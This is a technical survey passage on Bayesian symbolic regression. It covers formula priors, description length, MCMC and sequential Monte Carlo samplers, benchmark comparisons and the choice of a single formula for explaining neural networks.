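Uniform operator weights give a logarithm the same weight as a sum. Guimerà and colleagues instead counted how often each operation occurs in 4,080 formulas from the Wikipedia pages on scientific equations named after people. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, contributes two products, one division and one square. The formulas contain 0.312 sums on average, so at least 68.8% of them contain none.

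They then looked for the least committal prior that reproduces the average count of every operation and the average of its square. The solution has the form

−ln p(f) = constant + Σ [a_o n_o(f) + b_o n_o(f)²]

where n_o(f) is the number of times operation o occurs in f, and the sum runs over all operations. (The paper prints the sum as p(f) itself. The maximum-entropy principle it relies on gives the exponential form, and so does its fitting rule, which raises a_o whenever operation o turns up too often.) To fit the numbers a_o and b_o, their program repeatedly generates between one and ten million formulas, compares the counts with Wikipedia's and adjusts.

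The prior makes formulas unlike those on Wikipedia less probable but does not rule them out. Guimerà and colleagues call their choice of collection "somewhat arbitrary" and expect that users may need to change it. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) did so, using a prior made for the thermodynamics of adsorption, the process by which molecules stick to a surface.

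Counting operations ignores how they fit together. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, compare

sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) and sin(x₀) + sin(x₁)

Both formulas have two sines, one sum and two variables, so the frequency prior gives them the same probability, though a physicist would expect to meet the second far more often. With Strouwen's branching probabilities and sine on the list, the tree-growing prior makes the second formula only 4% more probable than the first.

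Bartlett and colleagues used an n-gram model, a language-modelling method that predicts a word from the few words before it. In a formula's tree, a node's ancestors take the place of the preceding words. They found that including the parent node changed the probabilities considerably and that adding the grandparent changed them much less, so they used only the parent and, where there is one, the left-hand sibling. The nested formula's probability then includes a factor for a sine directly inside a sine, which is small because scientific formulas rarely contain that.

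Their collection has 161 equations, 120 from physics textbooks and 41 from Wikipedia. When a combination never occurs in it, the model uses the frequencies of shorter combinations instead. This keeps new formulas possible, but it can give too high a probability to an unseen combination whose parts are common. The penalties can also reflect habits of notation. For one formula, the penalty for dividing by a constant was 0.41 nats lower than for multiplying by a constant, although the two are equivalent when the constant is free.

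Reuter and de Franca warn that this prior depends heavily on the collection and could keep a search from finding reasonable new formulas. They also point out that Bartlett and colleagues tested it only for ranking a complete list of short formulas, not for guiding a search.

### Priors as codes

Any prior can serve as a code. If a sender and a receiver agree on the probabilities of the possible messages, the most efficient code gives a message of probability p a length of −log₂ p bits. To send x₁x₂ under Strouwen's prior, the sender needs 0.15 bits to signal that the root branches and 2.81 bits to name multiplication. Each of the two variables then takes 1.17 bits to signal that the node does not branch and 1 bit to pick the variable. The total is 7.3 bits, or 5.05 nats. The formula lt(x₁x₂) takes 10.2 bits, not counting its constants.

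The description length adds the cost of stating the formula's errors, which is the negative log-likelihood. Guimerà and colleagues approximate the total as

L(f) ≈ B(f)/2 − ln p(f)

where B is the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that combines the best achievable fit with a charge of ln N for each constant. The formula with the smallest L is the one with the highest posterior probability.

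Minimum description length, or MDL, starts from the other end. The analyst designs a code for formulas, and the code implies a prior. In the version that Bartlett and colleagues describe, a tree with k nodes of n different kinds costs k ln n nats. A constant θ costs

ln(|θ|/s) − ½ ln 3

where s measures how precisely the data determine it. A coefficient of 0.8 with s = 0.05 costs 2.2 nats. If s is 0.005, the sender has to transmit more digits and the cost rises to 4.5. Changing the units multiplies θ and s by the same factor, so the cost stays put and the trouble with 800 doesn't arise.

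Bartlett and colleagues tested several of these rules on five simple functions with added noise, ranking every formula of up to eight nodes. MDL without any collection of equations usually did best. For instance, it always recovered √x, which the n-gram rules often ranked third, behind the more general x^θ. The n-gram prior did better on 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), which resembles an equation from a science textbook.

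At the opposite extreme, *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* (Bomarito and Leser, 2025) gives every structure the same prior probability. Reuter and de Franca explain that the only penalty on complexity then comes from the marginal likelihood. In the earlier example, this would remove the 2.0 nats for the lt node but leave the 6.0 nats for a and b.

A formula can be complicated without containing any constants, and a uniform prior does not penalise that complexity. It makes exp(exp(x₁x₂)) as probable as x₁x₂. Guimerà and colleagues argue that some elaborate structure with very few constants will always fit a finite dataset closely. A uniform prior also can't sum to one over infinitely many structures, so in practice a size limit has to help keep formulas short.

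Even so, Bomarito and Leser's program had lower errors than three genetic-programming searches on noisy datasets, for both training data and new data. They credit this partly to how the program samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

Leaving the penalty to the marginal likelihood makes the prior on constants more important. Bartlett and colleagues point out that widening a constant's prior range lowers the marginal likelihood even when the fitted formula stays the same. Making a uniform range 100 times wider lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.6 nats per constant, which could easily reverse a ranking. They address this with the fractional Bayes factor, which in effect uses a small part of the data to set the prior on the constants and the rest to compare formulas. With their chosen fraction, 1/√N, the penalty is about ¼ ln N nats per constant, or 1.2 nats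 at N = 100 and 2.3 at N = 10,000.

### What the posterior converges to

Roy and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, nearly all the posterior probability in a model of this kind ends up on formulas close to the function underlying the data. Their model is a weighted sum of a fixed number of trees, and they assume that the data are a fixed function plus independent Gaussian noise with a variance above zero. The result also requires that larger and larger trees can approximate the function as closely as desired, and that some technical conditions hold. They measure closeness by the root-mean-square gap at the inputs in the data. When an exact formula of finite size exists, this gap shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N, the usual rate for estimating a few constants.

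The theorem concerns only the values a formula outputs. Roy and colleagues state that it doesn't imply recovery of a unique formula, or of the simplest one, because different expressions can give the same outputs.

A trained network meets some of these assumptions. The approximation assumption is easy to meet if the operators include addition, multiplication and negation. Trees can then express any polynomial with whole-number coefficients and no constant term, and the weights outside the trees can rescale it and add a constant. By Weierstrass's approximation theorem, such polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, and the usual networks are continuous.

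The theorem requires noise, but a network's outputs have none. An analyst could meet this requirement by adding noise to the recorded outputs, but that would discard information.

Another condition is that a tree's output grows at most exponentially with its number of operators. Repeated exponentials violate this: starting from 1, three of them give about 3.8 million, and a fourth gives e raised to that power. Inverses also violate it, because a tree can divide by x − x. Strouwen's list contains both operators, so it would meet this condition only if the program capped their values. Roy and colleagues also use trees without constants, so the theorem doesn't cover lt nodes, and they name constants inside trees as future work.

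Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem allows formulas to grow longer as the number of queries increases. A second theorem covers functions that the model can't approximate arbitrarily well. For these, the posterior concentrates on formulas whose error is close to the smallest the model can achieve, but the permitted tree size also grows with the data.

An experiment by Guimerà and colleagues shows this growth on a small scale. They generated data from Bessel functions, which describe the vibrations of a drum, among other things, and have no closed form in the operators their program used. The program found formulas as accurate as high-order series expansions. When they added noise and restricted the program to short expansions, the order of the expansion it found rose from first to second to third as the noise fell and the data covered a wider range.

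### Short formulas and readable ones

All these priors except the uniform one charge for nodes or operators, and people who use them usually want something readable. The two can come apart. Bartlett and colleagues reanalysed 1,590 measurements of supernovae to find how the expansion rate of the universe depends on x, which is 1 plus the redshift and is larger for earlier times. For the square of the expansion rate, MDL chose

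θ₀x^x

This formula has only five nodes, while the standard cosmological model gives θ₀ + θ₁x³, which has seven. A cosmologist can interpret the longer formula at once, because θ₁x³ is the contribution of matter, which was denser when the universe was smaller, and θ₀ is a constant background energy. The term x^x is hard to interpret and rarely appears in empirical science. When the n-gram prior replaced the penalty on nodes, x^x dropped out of the top four and the standard formula came fourth.

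A formula's familiarity matters, but counting its nodes doesn't measure it. The n-gram prior captures some of this familiarity, but not reliably. When Bartlett and colleagues combined this prior with the fractional Bayes factor, the top formula was a constant raised to the power 1/(θ₁ + 2x), which they found "somewhat unappealing".

Strouwen's prior also doesn't account for units. The formulas ma and m + a have three nodes each and the same prior probability, but if m is a mass and a is an acceleration, m + a is meaningless. Guimerà and colleagues suggest building consistency of units into the prior when the units are known. This takes some care with networks, because people often rescale the inputs before training, which removes the units.

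The node count also doesn't reflect how a formula divides into parts. Roy and colleagues searched for formulas that predict how well certain oxides work as catalysts. The shortest of their five final formulas has 26 nodes, but it is a sum of five terms, each with one or two variables, so a chemist can consider them one at a time. A chain of seven nested operations might be harder to follow, because the effect of the innermost one depends on all the others.

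A formula does not include the meaning of its variables. If the target network is a component of a larger one, its inputs may be the activations of hidden neurons. A product of two activations is as short as the ma in F = ma, but it explains very little until someone works out what those neurons respond to.

None of these priors was fitted to measurements of how well people understand formulas. Researchers could collect such measurements by showing people a formula and asking them to predict its output for a new input, or to say whether the output rises or falls when one variable increases. A prior fitted to the results would be better justified as a preference for interpretable formulas than one based on node counts.

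Collections of human formulas can also be less useful for explaining a network, because they may lack operators the network uses. Bartlett and colleagues' 161 equations include powers, logarithms and sines, but not max, which many networks apply in every hidden neuron. For the dial network, a prior fitted to those equations would favour √(x²) over the equivalent max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which is closer to the network's own steps. Strouwen's list contains neither max nor a square root, so it can't express that function exactly.

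This bias may be useful for checking whether a network trained on physical data has learned a recognisable law. Researchers who want to know how the network computes its output would do better to fit the prior to formulas already confirmed inside other networks, though they would need a different prior to find the first of those formulas.

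## Sampling formulas from the posterior

A prior and a likelihood give each formula's posterior probability only up to a constant. Finding that constant would require adding up prior times likelihood over every formula in the search space. Jin and colleagues tested their sampler on problems with two input variables and nine operators. A direct count for that setting gives about 320,000 trees of up to seven nodes, and each further node multiplies the number by roughly nine. A computer can score all the small trees, but there are too many trees with 20 or 30 nodes to score them all.

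Markov chain Monte Carlo uses only the ratio of two formulas' posterior probabilities, so the unknown constant cancels. Suppose formula A is ten times as probable as formula B, and the chain is as likely to propose A from B as B from A. If it always accepts a move from B to A but accepts a move from A to B one time in ten, it moves equally often in both directions when it spends ten times as long at A as at B. Over a long run, the share of time the chain spends at each formula approaches that formula's posterior probability.

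### One step of the random walk

Jin and colleagues' sampler picks one of seven moves at random. For the tree x₁ × exp(x₂), which has two operators and no constants, their rules give these probabilities.

| Move | Effect | Possible result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | replaces a variable with a random subtree | x₁ × exp(x₂ + x₁) | 0.33 |
| Prune | replaces an operator and everything below it with a variable | x₁ × x₂ | 0 |
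| Insert | adds an operator above an existing node | x₁ × (−exp(x₂)) | 0.20 |
| Delete | removes an operator and puts one of its inputs in its place | exp(x₂) | 0.13 |
| Reassign operator | changes one operator | x₁ + exp(x₂) | 0.17 |
| Reassign variable | changes one variable | x₁ × exp(x₁) | 0.17 |
| Stay | keeps the tree and redraws its constants | none here | 0 |

The program then accepts the proposed tree with probability R, or with certainty if R is above 1, where

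R = (likelihood ratio) × (prior ratio) × q(old | new) / q(new | old)

Both ratios have the new tree in the numerator. q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new tree from the old one, and q(old | new) is the probability of proposing the old tree from the new one. Without the last factor, the chain would visit some trees too often just because they are easy to reach.

Suppose a network computes 0.8x₁x₂ and is given 100 queries in which x₁ and x₂ vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The tolerance σ is still 0.5, and the prior is the earlier one with seven operators. The current tree is x₁ + x₂, which has a mean squared gap of 2.64. The program picks the root and changes + to ×, which cuts the gap to 0.04 and raises the log-likelihood by 100 × (2.64 − 0.04)/(2 × 0.25) = 520 nats. The two trees have the same prior probability, and the move is equally likely in both directions,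 so R is e⁵²⁰ and the program accepts the change.

Next the program proposes inserting a minus sign at the top, giving −(x₁x₂). Here it chooses an insertion with probability 1/3, the root out of three nodes with probability 1/3, and negation with probability 1/7, so q(new | old) is 1/63. From the new tree, it would choose a deletion with probability 2/15 and remove the minus sign half the time, so q(old | new) is 1/15. The correction factor is 63/15, or 4.2, and the prior makes the new tree 7.4 times less probable, so R would be about 0.57 if the fit stayed the same. But the gap rises to 3.24, which lowers log R by 640 nats, so the program rejects the proposal and stays at x₁x₂.

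The zero probability for Prune looks like a mistake in the published rules. Grow and Prune share a third of the probability, and the formula gives all of it to Grow until the tree has seven operators. Some moves then cannot be reversed in one step. For example, one Grow turns x₁ × x₂ into x₁ × exp(exp(x₂)), but undoing it takes two deletions, so q(old | new) is zero and a program that followed the rules exactly would always reject the change.

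The published algorithm also errs by adding a tree to its output only when it accepts a proposal. A correct sampler counts the current tree again after each rejection. Suppose there are only two formulas, with posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the program always proposes the other one. The list of accepted formulas then alternates between them, so each makes up half of it. Jin and colleagues' output can still supply good formulas, but a formula's frequency in it doesn't estimate that formula's posterior probability.

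### When the number of constants changes

If the inserted operator is lt(x) = ax + b, the new tree's prior includes a density over a and b, which can't be compared directly with the plain probability of x₁x₂.

Reversible-jump MCMC fixes this by matching dimensions. The program draws extra random numbers so that both sides of the comparison have the same number of continuous quantities, then divides by the density of the numbers it drew. In this example it draws a and b from their priors, so their prior density appears in the numerator of R as part of the new tree's prior and in the denominator as the density of the draw, and it cancels. R is then the likelihood ratio times 0.53, which is the move's correction factor of 3.9 divided by the 7.4-fold penalty for the extra node.

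If the program draws a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the mean squared gap falls from 0.04 to 0.02, the likelihood rises by a factor of 55, R is about 29, and the program accepts the proposal. If it draws a = 1.3 and b = −0.4, the mean squared gap rises to 0.41, the log-likelihood drops by 74 nats, and the program rejects the proposal. Both proposals make the same structural change. Only about 2% of draws from the priors lead to acceptance, even though the new structure contains the exact formula.

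When the tree already has constants, Jin and colleagues replace each old constant θ with (θ + u)/2, its average with a fresh draw u. The program uses (θ − u)/2 as the extra number that makes the step reversible. This map halves areas in the plane of θ and u, so R gains a factor of ½, called a Jacobian, for each old constant. Removing an lt node uses the inverse map, with a factor of 2.

The mathematics is sound, but the averaging disturbs constants that already fit. Suppose a tree contains a = 0.8 and b = 0, both correct, and the program adds a second lt node elsewhere. With prior variances of 1, both constants end up within 0.05 of their old values only about once in 160 attempts. When the number of constants doesn't change, the program redraws all of them from their priors. For lt(x₁x₂), it would accept about one redraw in 200 with 100 queries and one in 20,000 with 10,000 queries, because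 more queries narrow the range of constants that fit. Querying a network takes little compute, so it is easy to collect more data, but this sampler becomes less efficient as the number of queries grows.

### Adding up several small trees

The full model is a weighted sum of K trees:

output = β₀ + β₁g₁(x) + … + β_K g_K(x) + error

The program updates the trees one after another. For each proposal, it refits all the weights β by least squares and then calculates R. One run on a target with four terms returned

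−0.02 − 1.30(x₀³ + 1.30x₁ + 0.09) + 0.49(5.05x₀⁴ + x₁² + 0.31)

This multiplies out to 2.47x₀⁴ − 1.30x₀³ + 0.49x₁² − 1.69x₁ + 0.01. The target was 2.5x₀⁴ − 1.3x₀³ + 0.5x₁² − 1.7x₁, so two trees were enough to approximate its four terms.

Least squares makes the search easier, but the objection by Roy and colleagues applies. Least squares treats the weights as known exactly, so the result is no longer a full posterior. The program uses the data once to choose the best weights and again to score the trees, without the penalty that averaging over the weights would add. Much of this missing penalty is the same for every candidate, because each has K + 1 weights. The remaining differences matter most when two trees have nearly the same output. For example, 6x − 6 sin(x) stays within about 5% of x³ between −1 and 1. Least squares adds no penalty for large weights that cancel, so this sum can replace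 x³ and mislead a reader about which functions matter.

### The first benchmark

Jin and colleagues compared their sampler with genetic programming on six formulas:

- f₁ = 2.5x₀⁴ − 1.3x₀³ + 0.5x₁² − 1.7x₁
- f₂ = 8x₀² + 8x₁³ − 15
- f₃ = 0.2x₀³ + 0.5x₁³ − 1.2x₁ − 0.5x₀
- f₄ = 1.5 exp(x₀) + 5 cos(x₁)
- f₅ = 6 sin(x₀) cos(x₁)
- f₆ = 1.35x₀x₁ + 5.5 sin((x₀ − 1)(x₁ − 1))

Jin and colleagues ran each program 50 times on each formula, giving it 100 points with both inputs between −3 and 3. The outputs at these points were computed directly from the formula, so like a network's outputs they contained no noise. The sampler used K = 2. They measured the root-mean-square error on 30 new points in the same range and on 30 points with both inputs between 3 and 6. The table gives averages over the 50 runs, with the sampler first and genetic programming second.

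| Target | Error, −3 to 3 | Error, 3 to 6 | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2.04 / 4.25 | 118.5 / 203.3 | 22.2 / 40.9 |
| f₂ | 6.84 / 2.92 | 128.3 / 174.0 | 12.3 / 54.5 |
| f₃ | 0.21 / 0.60 | 15.2 / 34.1 | 27.2 / 22.9 |
| f₄ | 0.16 / 0.84 | 12.1 / 31.7 | 13.6 / 22.8 |
| f₅ | 0.66 / 0.72 | 1.4 / 4.5 | 31.3 / 19.8 |
| f₆ | 4.63 / 3.70 | 14.4 / 11.1 | 20.1 / 21.2 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate on every target except f₆ and gives smaller trees. The sampler did have the lower error on five of the six targets outside the training range, but within that range genetic programming also had the lower error on f₂. Genetic programming produced smaller trees on f₃ and f₅, and the two methods' trees were almost the same size on f₆.

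The number of trees that genetic programming generated is also unclear. Jin and colleagues give a total of 200,000, but they also describe 200 generations of 100 trees, which makes 20,000. The sampler generated 100,000 trees, so it had half as many attempts as genetic programming if the first figure is right, and five times as many if the second is.

The exact formula for f₂ needs only the trees x₀² and x₁³, which have two nodes each because squaring and cubing were on the operator list. That list allows 12 trees of one or two nodes, which make 66 pairs. A program that fitted weights to every pair would have found f₂ almost at once, and f₄ too. Yet after 100,000 trees, the sampler's error on the training points for f₂ averaged 7.30, with a standard deviation of 10.19. Leaving out the 8x₀² term gives an error of about 21.5. If 17 of the 50 runs had found x₁³ but missed x₀², and the other 33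 had succeeded, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly as reported.

The results of changing K, the number of trees, support this reading. With four trees instead of two, the average error on new points for f₂ fell from 6.84 to 0.02. Two trees could already express f₂, so the extra ones must have helped the search, probably because the program could try a new term without dismantling a useful one. Eight trees did worse than four on f₅ and f₆. The error on f₅ was 0.66 with two trees, 0.29 with four and 0.42 with eight, and on f₆ it was 4.63, 4.00 and 5.28. Jin and colleagues found that when K was larger than necessary, the surplus trees received small weights.

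### Why chains get stuck

In the dial example, √(x²) and max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) both match the network exactly and have high posterior probability, but the short sequences of edits between them pass through formulas with almost none. A chain at √(x²) can propose deleting the square root, which leaves x². With 200 queries spread between −1 and 1 and σ = 0.1, that step lowers the log-likelihood by 333 nats, so the program would accept it with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. Deleting the square instead leaves √x, which has no real value for negative inputs.

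More queries make it harder for the sampler to move between good formulas, because it has to pass through bad ones and each query adds evidence against them. With 2,000 queries, deleting the square root lowers the log-likelihood by 3,333 nats. These barriers grow without limit as the analyst adds queries, but tempering the likelihood lowers them.

Some detours avoid the barriers by keeping the fit exact at every step. Adding max at the top, with x as its second input, turns √(x²) into max(√(x²), x), which has the same value everywhere. Replacing the subtree √(x²) with −x then gives max(−x, x), which is also exact. Jin and colleagues' sampler can take the first step but not the second, because it has no move that replaces a whole subtree. A program that rejects any formula equivalent to an earlier one would block the first step if it recognised the equivalence.

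The posterior for a real dataset can also have many separate peaks. Guimerà and colleagues applied their sampler to 1930s measurements of turbulent friction in rough pipes. A typical run found many formulas that fitted all the data very well, and none was overwhelmingly more plausible than the others.

### What later samplers changed

Guimerà and colleagues' program, the Bayesian machine scientist, scores each tree with the Bayesian information criterion. This keeps the constants out of the random walk, so the program needs no reversible jumps. Each move adds or removes the root, replaces a subtree that contains at most one operator, or replaces a single node. In principle, these moves can lead from any formula to any other. The program also uses parallel tempering, which runs several chains with the likelihood raised to different powers and sometimes swaps their formulas. A formula found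 by a chain that moves freely can then reach the chain that samples the real posterior.

Scoring a tree at its fitted constants can also be unreliable. Reuter and de Franca explain that the likelihood can have several peaks as the constants vary, and that the usual error estimates describe only the peak the fit reached. A tree such as sin(ax) can have many peaks, one for each value of a that happens to line up with part of the data. If the optimiser stops at a poor peak, the sampler may reject the correct structure.

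Bomarito and Leser replace the single chain with a population of 2,000 formulas, using a method called sequential Monte Carlo. The likelihood starts with a power φ of 0, so at first only the prior counts, and φ rises in steps to 1. After each step, the program does the following:

1. It gives each formula a weight according to how well it fits under the new φ.
2. It draws a new population in proportion to the weights, so good formulas multiply and poor ones disappear.
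3. It runs ten short Markov chain steps on every formula, so that the copies become different again.

A small φ makes barriers easy to cross. A proposal that loses 20 nats has an acceptance probability of about two in a billion at φ = 1, but 37% at φ = 0.05. Copies also help with the constants, because the program starts the optimiser from a new random point for each copy.

The program chooses each increase in φ so that the weights stay nearly equal. On one test problem, φ had reached only about 0.022 after 80% of the computation, then rose to 1 in the remaining 20%. With 500 data points, a φ of 0.022 gives the data about as much influence as 11 points would normally have.

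An earlier draft of *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* compares this method with a single chain on a toy problem, fitting 25 noisy points from a bell curve with only the four arithmetic operators. Both methods scored about 186,000 formulas per run. The single chain accepted 4.3% of its proposals and found one peak of the posterior. The population accepted about 15.1% and found several peaks, and it ran 15 times faster because it could score formulas in parallel.

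This comparison covers only one small problem, and it favours the population because some proposals use crossover, which combines two formulas, and a single chain has no second formula to combine with. Both methods also omitted the factor q(old | new)/q(new | old). If x₁x₂ and −(x₁x₂) from the earlier example were the only two trees, this omission would make the longer tree appear about a quarter as often as it should. Bomarito and Leser expect the reweighting to counteract this bias in the population but don't measure how well it does.

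Bomarito and Leser's main test used 12 difficult physics formulas, with 500 training points for each and noise equal to 10% of a typical output. They repeated each run 20 times. Their method overfitted on 5 of the 12 problems, while the three versions of genetic programming overfitted on almost all. One of those versions scored formulas by the same marginal likelihood, which helped only modestly. Another selected good formulas more aggressively, which made overfitting worse. Bomarito and Leser therefore credit most of the improvement to raising φ gradually and sometimes accepting worse formulas. Their method usually encountered about half as many distinct formulas as genetic programming, but it admitted more of them to the population.

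HierBOSSS, the program by Roy and colleagues, can average over the weights exactly because the integral has a closed form under its prior. Its trees contain no constants, so it doesn't need reversible jumps. It adds a move that replaces a whole subtree, and it runs several chains from random starting points.

The width of the prior on the weights is proportional to the error's standard deviation, so when outputs have no noise and a formula fits exactly, even ordinary weights are improbable under the prior. Suppose a network computes 2x₁x₂. The tree x₁x₂ needs a weight of 2, while the longer tree x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ needs a weight of 1. Under the default settings, the smaller weight gives the longer tree an advantage of about 0.55 nats per query, or 55 nats at 100 queries, far more than the prior's penalty for the longer tree. Noise or misfit shrinks the effect, and HierBOSSS simplifies its formulas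 afterwards, so the user may never see it. But it could distort which trees the sampler visits when a short exact formula exists.

Roy and colleagues tested HierBOSSS on five physics equations with 1,800 training points each, repeating each run five times. They ran eight other programs on the same data, including the Bayesian machine scientist and Jin and colleagues' sampler. These are average errors on noisy held-out data, so even a perfect formula would have an error close to the noise level.

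| Equation (noise) | HierBOSSS | Bayesian machine scientist | Jin and colleagues' sampler | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb's law (0.15) | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.147 |
| Force on a moving charge (0.25) | 0.244 | 0.244 | 24.876 | 0.244 |
| Forced oscillator (0.15) | 0.399 | 1.040 | 8.193 | 0.149 |
| Nonlinear oscillation (0.15) | 0.375 | 0.859 | 1.788 | 0.146 |
| Force on a magnetic moment (0.15) | 0.150 | 0.506 | 0.905 | 0.246 |

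HierBOSSS had a clear lead on the last and most complex equation, but it did not consistently outperform its competitors across simple, medium and complex equations, as Roy and colleagues say it does. On the forced oscillator, its error was more than twice that of SISSO++, which builds a huge list of candidate terms and selects a few, though SISSO++ had the advantage of a shorter operator list chosen for each equation. PySR, a genetic search program, did better on the nonlinear oscillation. HierBOSSS was faster than the two older Bayesian samplers, but on the last equation it took about 18 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for PySR.

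Jin and colleagues' sampler did poorly even on data without noise. On Coulomb's law, it explained only 21% of the variance in the held-out data, while the Bayesian machine scientist, PySR and SISSO++ fitted it essentially perfectly. A rival method's developers ran this test, and the older sampler might have done better with other settings. But it also often missed simple formulas in its own benchmark.

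Roy, Dey and Mallick (2026) argue that small random changes to a tree explore such spaces poorly, so *VaSST* replaces the random walk with a form of variational inference, which looks for the member of a simple family of distributions that lies closest to the posterior. The program starts from a full tree of fixed depth and gives every node a probability of branching and a probability for each operator and variable. These probabilities vary smoothly, so the program can improve them with the same kind of gradient-based optimisation that trains neural networks. It then draws ordinary trees from the probabilities and ranks them by a posterior score.

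Roy and colleagues report strong accuracy and recovery of known formulas on simulated data and physics equations. However, the method is limited as an approximation to the whole posterior because it treats the choices at different nodes as independent. Suppose sin(x₁) and exp(x₂) fit equally well, but sin(x₂) and exp(x₁) fit badly. Independent probabilities of one half for each operator and each variable would produce all four formulas equally often, so half the draws would fit badly. The optimisation can avoid this by settling on one of the two good formulas, but the draws then leave out the other.

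### Checking that a sampler has reached the posterior

A chain can be steady because it is stuck, so steadiness doesn't show that it has explored the posterior well. Roy and colleagues provide trace plots, which follow a chain from step to step, for one repetition of each equation. These plots can show that a chain is still improving, but not that it missed a separate group of good formulas. The effective sample size that Bomarito and Leser use can't show this either. It measures how evenly the weights are spread, so a population of 2,000 copies of one formula would get a perfect score.

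The most direct way to test a sampler is to run it on a search space small enough to list completely. Guimerà and colleagues did this with one variable, one constant, addition and sine, and trees of fewer than eight nodes. This space has 570 trees by a direct count, if x + c and c + x count separately. With no data and a uniform prior, their sampler visited all the formulas equally often, as it should. When they added noisy data generated from a + x + sin(x), it visited the more plausible formulas more often. Of the samplers described here, theirs is the only one with a published check against a complete list. Because the space is very small, the check gives little indication of how long a chain needs to run in a large one.

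Larger checks are feasible. Bartlett and colleagues scored every formula of up to eight nodes when they compared priors, and a sampler could be checked against a list like that. Jin and colleagues' 320,000 trees of up to seven nodes would also be manageable.

Running a sampler without data tests it even when the space is too large to list, because the prior probabilities are known. Under the tree-growing prior used above, x₁x₂ should make up 0.64% of the sample. A clearly different share would point to an error in the moves or in the correction factor. The test would also reveal whether the sampler was storing only accepted trees.

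With data, an analyst can start several chains from very different formulas and compare how often each chain visits each formula. If the chains disagree, at least some of them haven't converged. HierBOSSS combines the results of its chains before ranking the formulas, which makes good use of what each chain found but can hide such disagreement. An analyst can also score a formula already known to be good. If it scores much higher than anything in the sample, the sampler has missed an important part of the posterior. The runs on f₂ that ended with large errors fail this test, since a pair of two-node trees fits the data exactly.

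A chain that hasn't converged can still be useful as a search. The posterior ratio of any two formulas follows directly from their priors and likelihoods, so a program can rank the formulas it has visited without using how often it visited each one. Roy and colleagues do this because they consider visit counts unreliable in such a large space. This ranks the visited formulas correctly, but it can't show how much probability belongs to formulas the sampler never reached.

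## Choosing one formula from many samples

A sampler may return thousands of trees for one network, but most readers want a single formula. The tree with the highest posterior probability may not give the best formula, because many trees can represent the same function, as x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ do.

### Equal formulas, separate trees

If x₂ stays close to zero in the queries, x₁e^(x₂) and x₁ + x₁x₂ have nearly the same outputs, and a sampler finds both. Each sum or product can be written in either order, and each ordering is a different tree. So x₁e^(x₂) has two trees because it contains one product, and x₁ + x₁x₂ has four because it contains a sum and a product.

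| Function | Trees | Probability of each tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁e^(x₂) | 2 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | 4 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| All others | many | small | 0.08 |

The most probable tree expresses x₁e^(x₂), but the most probable function is x₁ + x₁x₂, which several trees express. In Strouwen's samples, several trees also expressed −x₁x₂.

Another defensible fix, besides adding up the trees, is to keep a single version of each function, as the program by Guimerà and colleagues does. With one tree each, x₁e^(x₂) scores higher, 0.18 to 0.14. The right choice depends on what the analyst meant the prior to express. If the analyst wanted a preference for short formulas and chose the tree-growing rule for convenience, the extra trees come only from the notation, and it seems better to count each function once. A sum of four different terms has 120 trees (24 orders times 5 ways of bracketing),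 and adding them all up can raise its log probability by 4.8 nats, which is more than the 3.9 nats that two operators subtract under Strouwen's prior.

Computer algebra catches many of these duplicates. Roy and colleagues leave them in during sampling. Afterwards, they drop the trees that contribute little to each weighted sum, refit the remaining weights, and simplify the result with SymPy, an algebra program. The sampler may never have visited the resulting formula, so an analyst who wants its posterior probability has to score it separately.

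Some programs prevent duplicates instead. The program in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2026) builds each tree from its ends upwards and never applies a function directly to its own inverse. It also forbids nested exponentials, nested sines and cosines, and applying operators such as the logarithm to a constant. These bans make the search space much smaller, but they can also remove useful formulas. Banning the square root of a square, for example, would rule out √(x²), the shortest exact formula for the dial network.

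Exact algebra can't merge formulas that are only nearly equal, such as a sine and a long fraction that approximates it. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) allows approximate rewriting. The method trains a network that is itself a long formula, then repeatedly proposes a shorter replacement for some part and refits all the constants. It accepts the change only if the error on separate data stays within a fixed bound set by the original formula, so small increases in error can't accumulate past that bound. In one case, a formula with 48 operations and 519 constants became 0.796e^(z₂) sin(z₁), where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of a few inputs. The method recovered the generating formula in 96 of the 104 cases where its list of functions could express it. Five of the eight misses kept a hyperbolic tangent in place of an exponential, with very small errors.

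An analyst can also group sampled formulas whose outputs agree to within the tolerance on a common set of inputs. The grouping depends on which inputs are chosen. Gao and colleagues point out that adding ε((x − m)/r)^k to a formula changes it by at most ε within a distance r of m, but the change grows rapidly outside that range. With ε = 0.01, m = 0, r = 1 and k = 10, the two versions differ by at most 0.01 between −1 and 1 and by about 10 at x = 2. Some inputs beyond the queried range are therefore worth including, because they show which formulas in a group differ there.

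### Posterior, description length and Occam's window

After grouping equal formulas, the analyst can choose the one with the highest posterior probability, which is also the one with the shortest description under the matching code. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo value this rule because it measures fit and complexity in the same units, so nobody has to decide how to weight one against the other. For a network, however, the analyst still sets that weighting indirectly by choosing the tolerance and the number of queries.

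Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested several rules on seven known functions. For each function they generated 100 noisy data points, then altered the true formula at random until they had 100 wrong formulas that all fitted those points better than the true one. They recorded where each rule ranked the true formula.

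| Rule | Penalty on complexity | Average rank of the true formula |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | nodes, kinds of symbol, precision of constants | 5.1 |
| Bayesian information criterion | ln N per constant | 6.0 |
| Akaike information criterion | 2 per constant | 8.9 |
| Training error alone | none | 61.7 |

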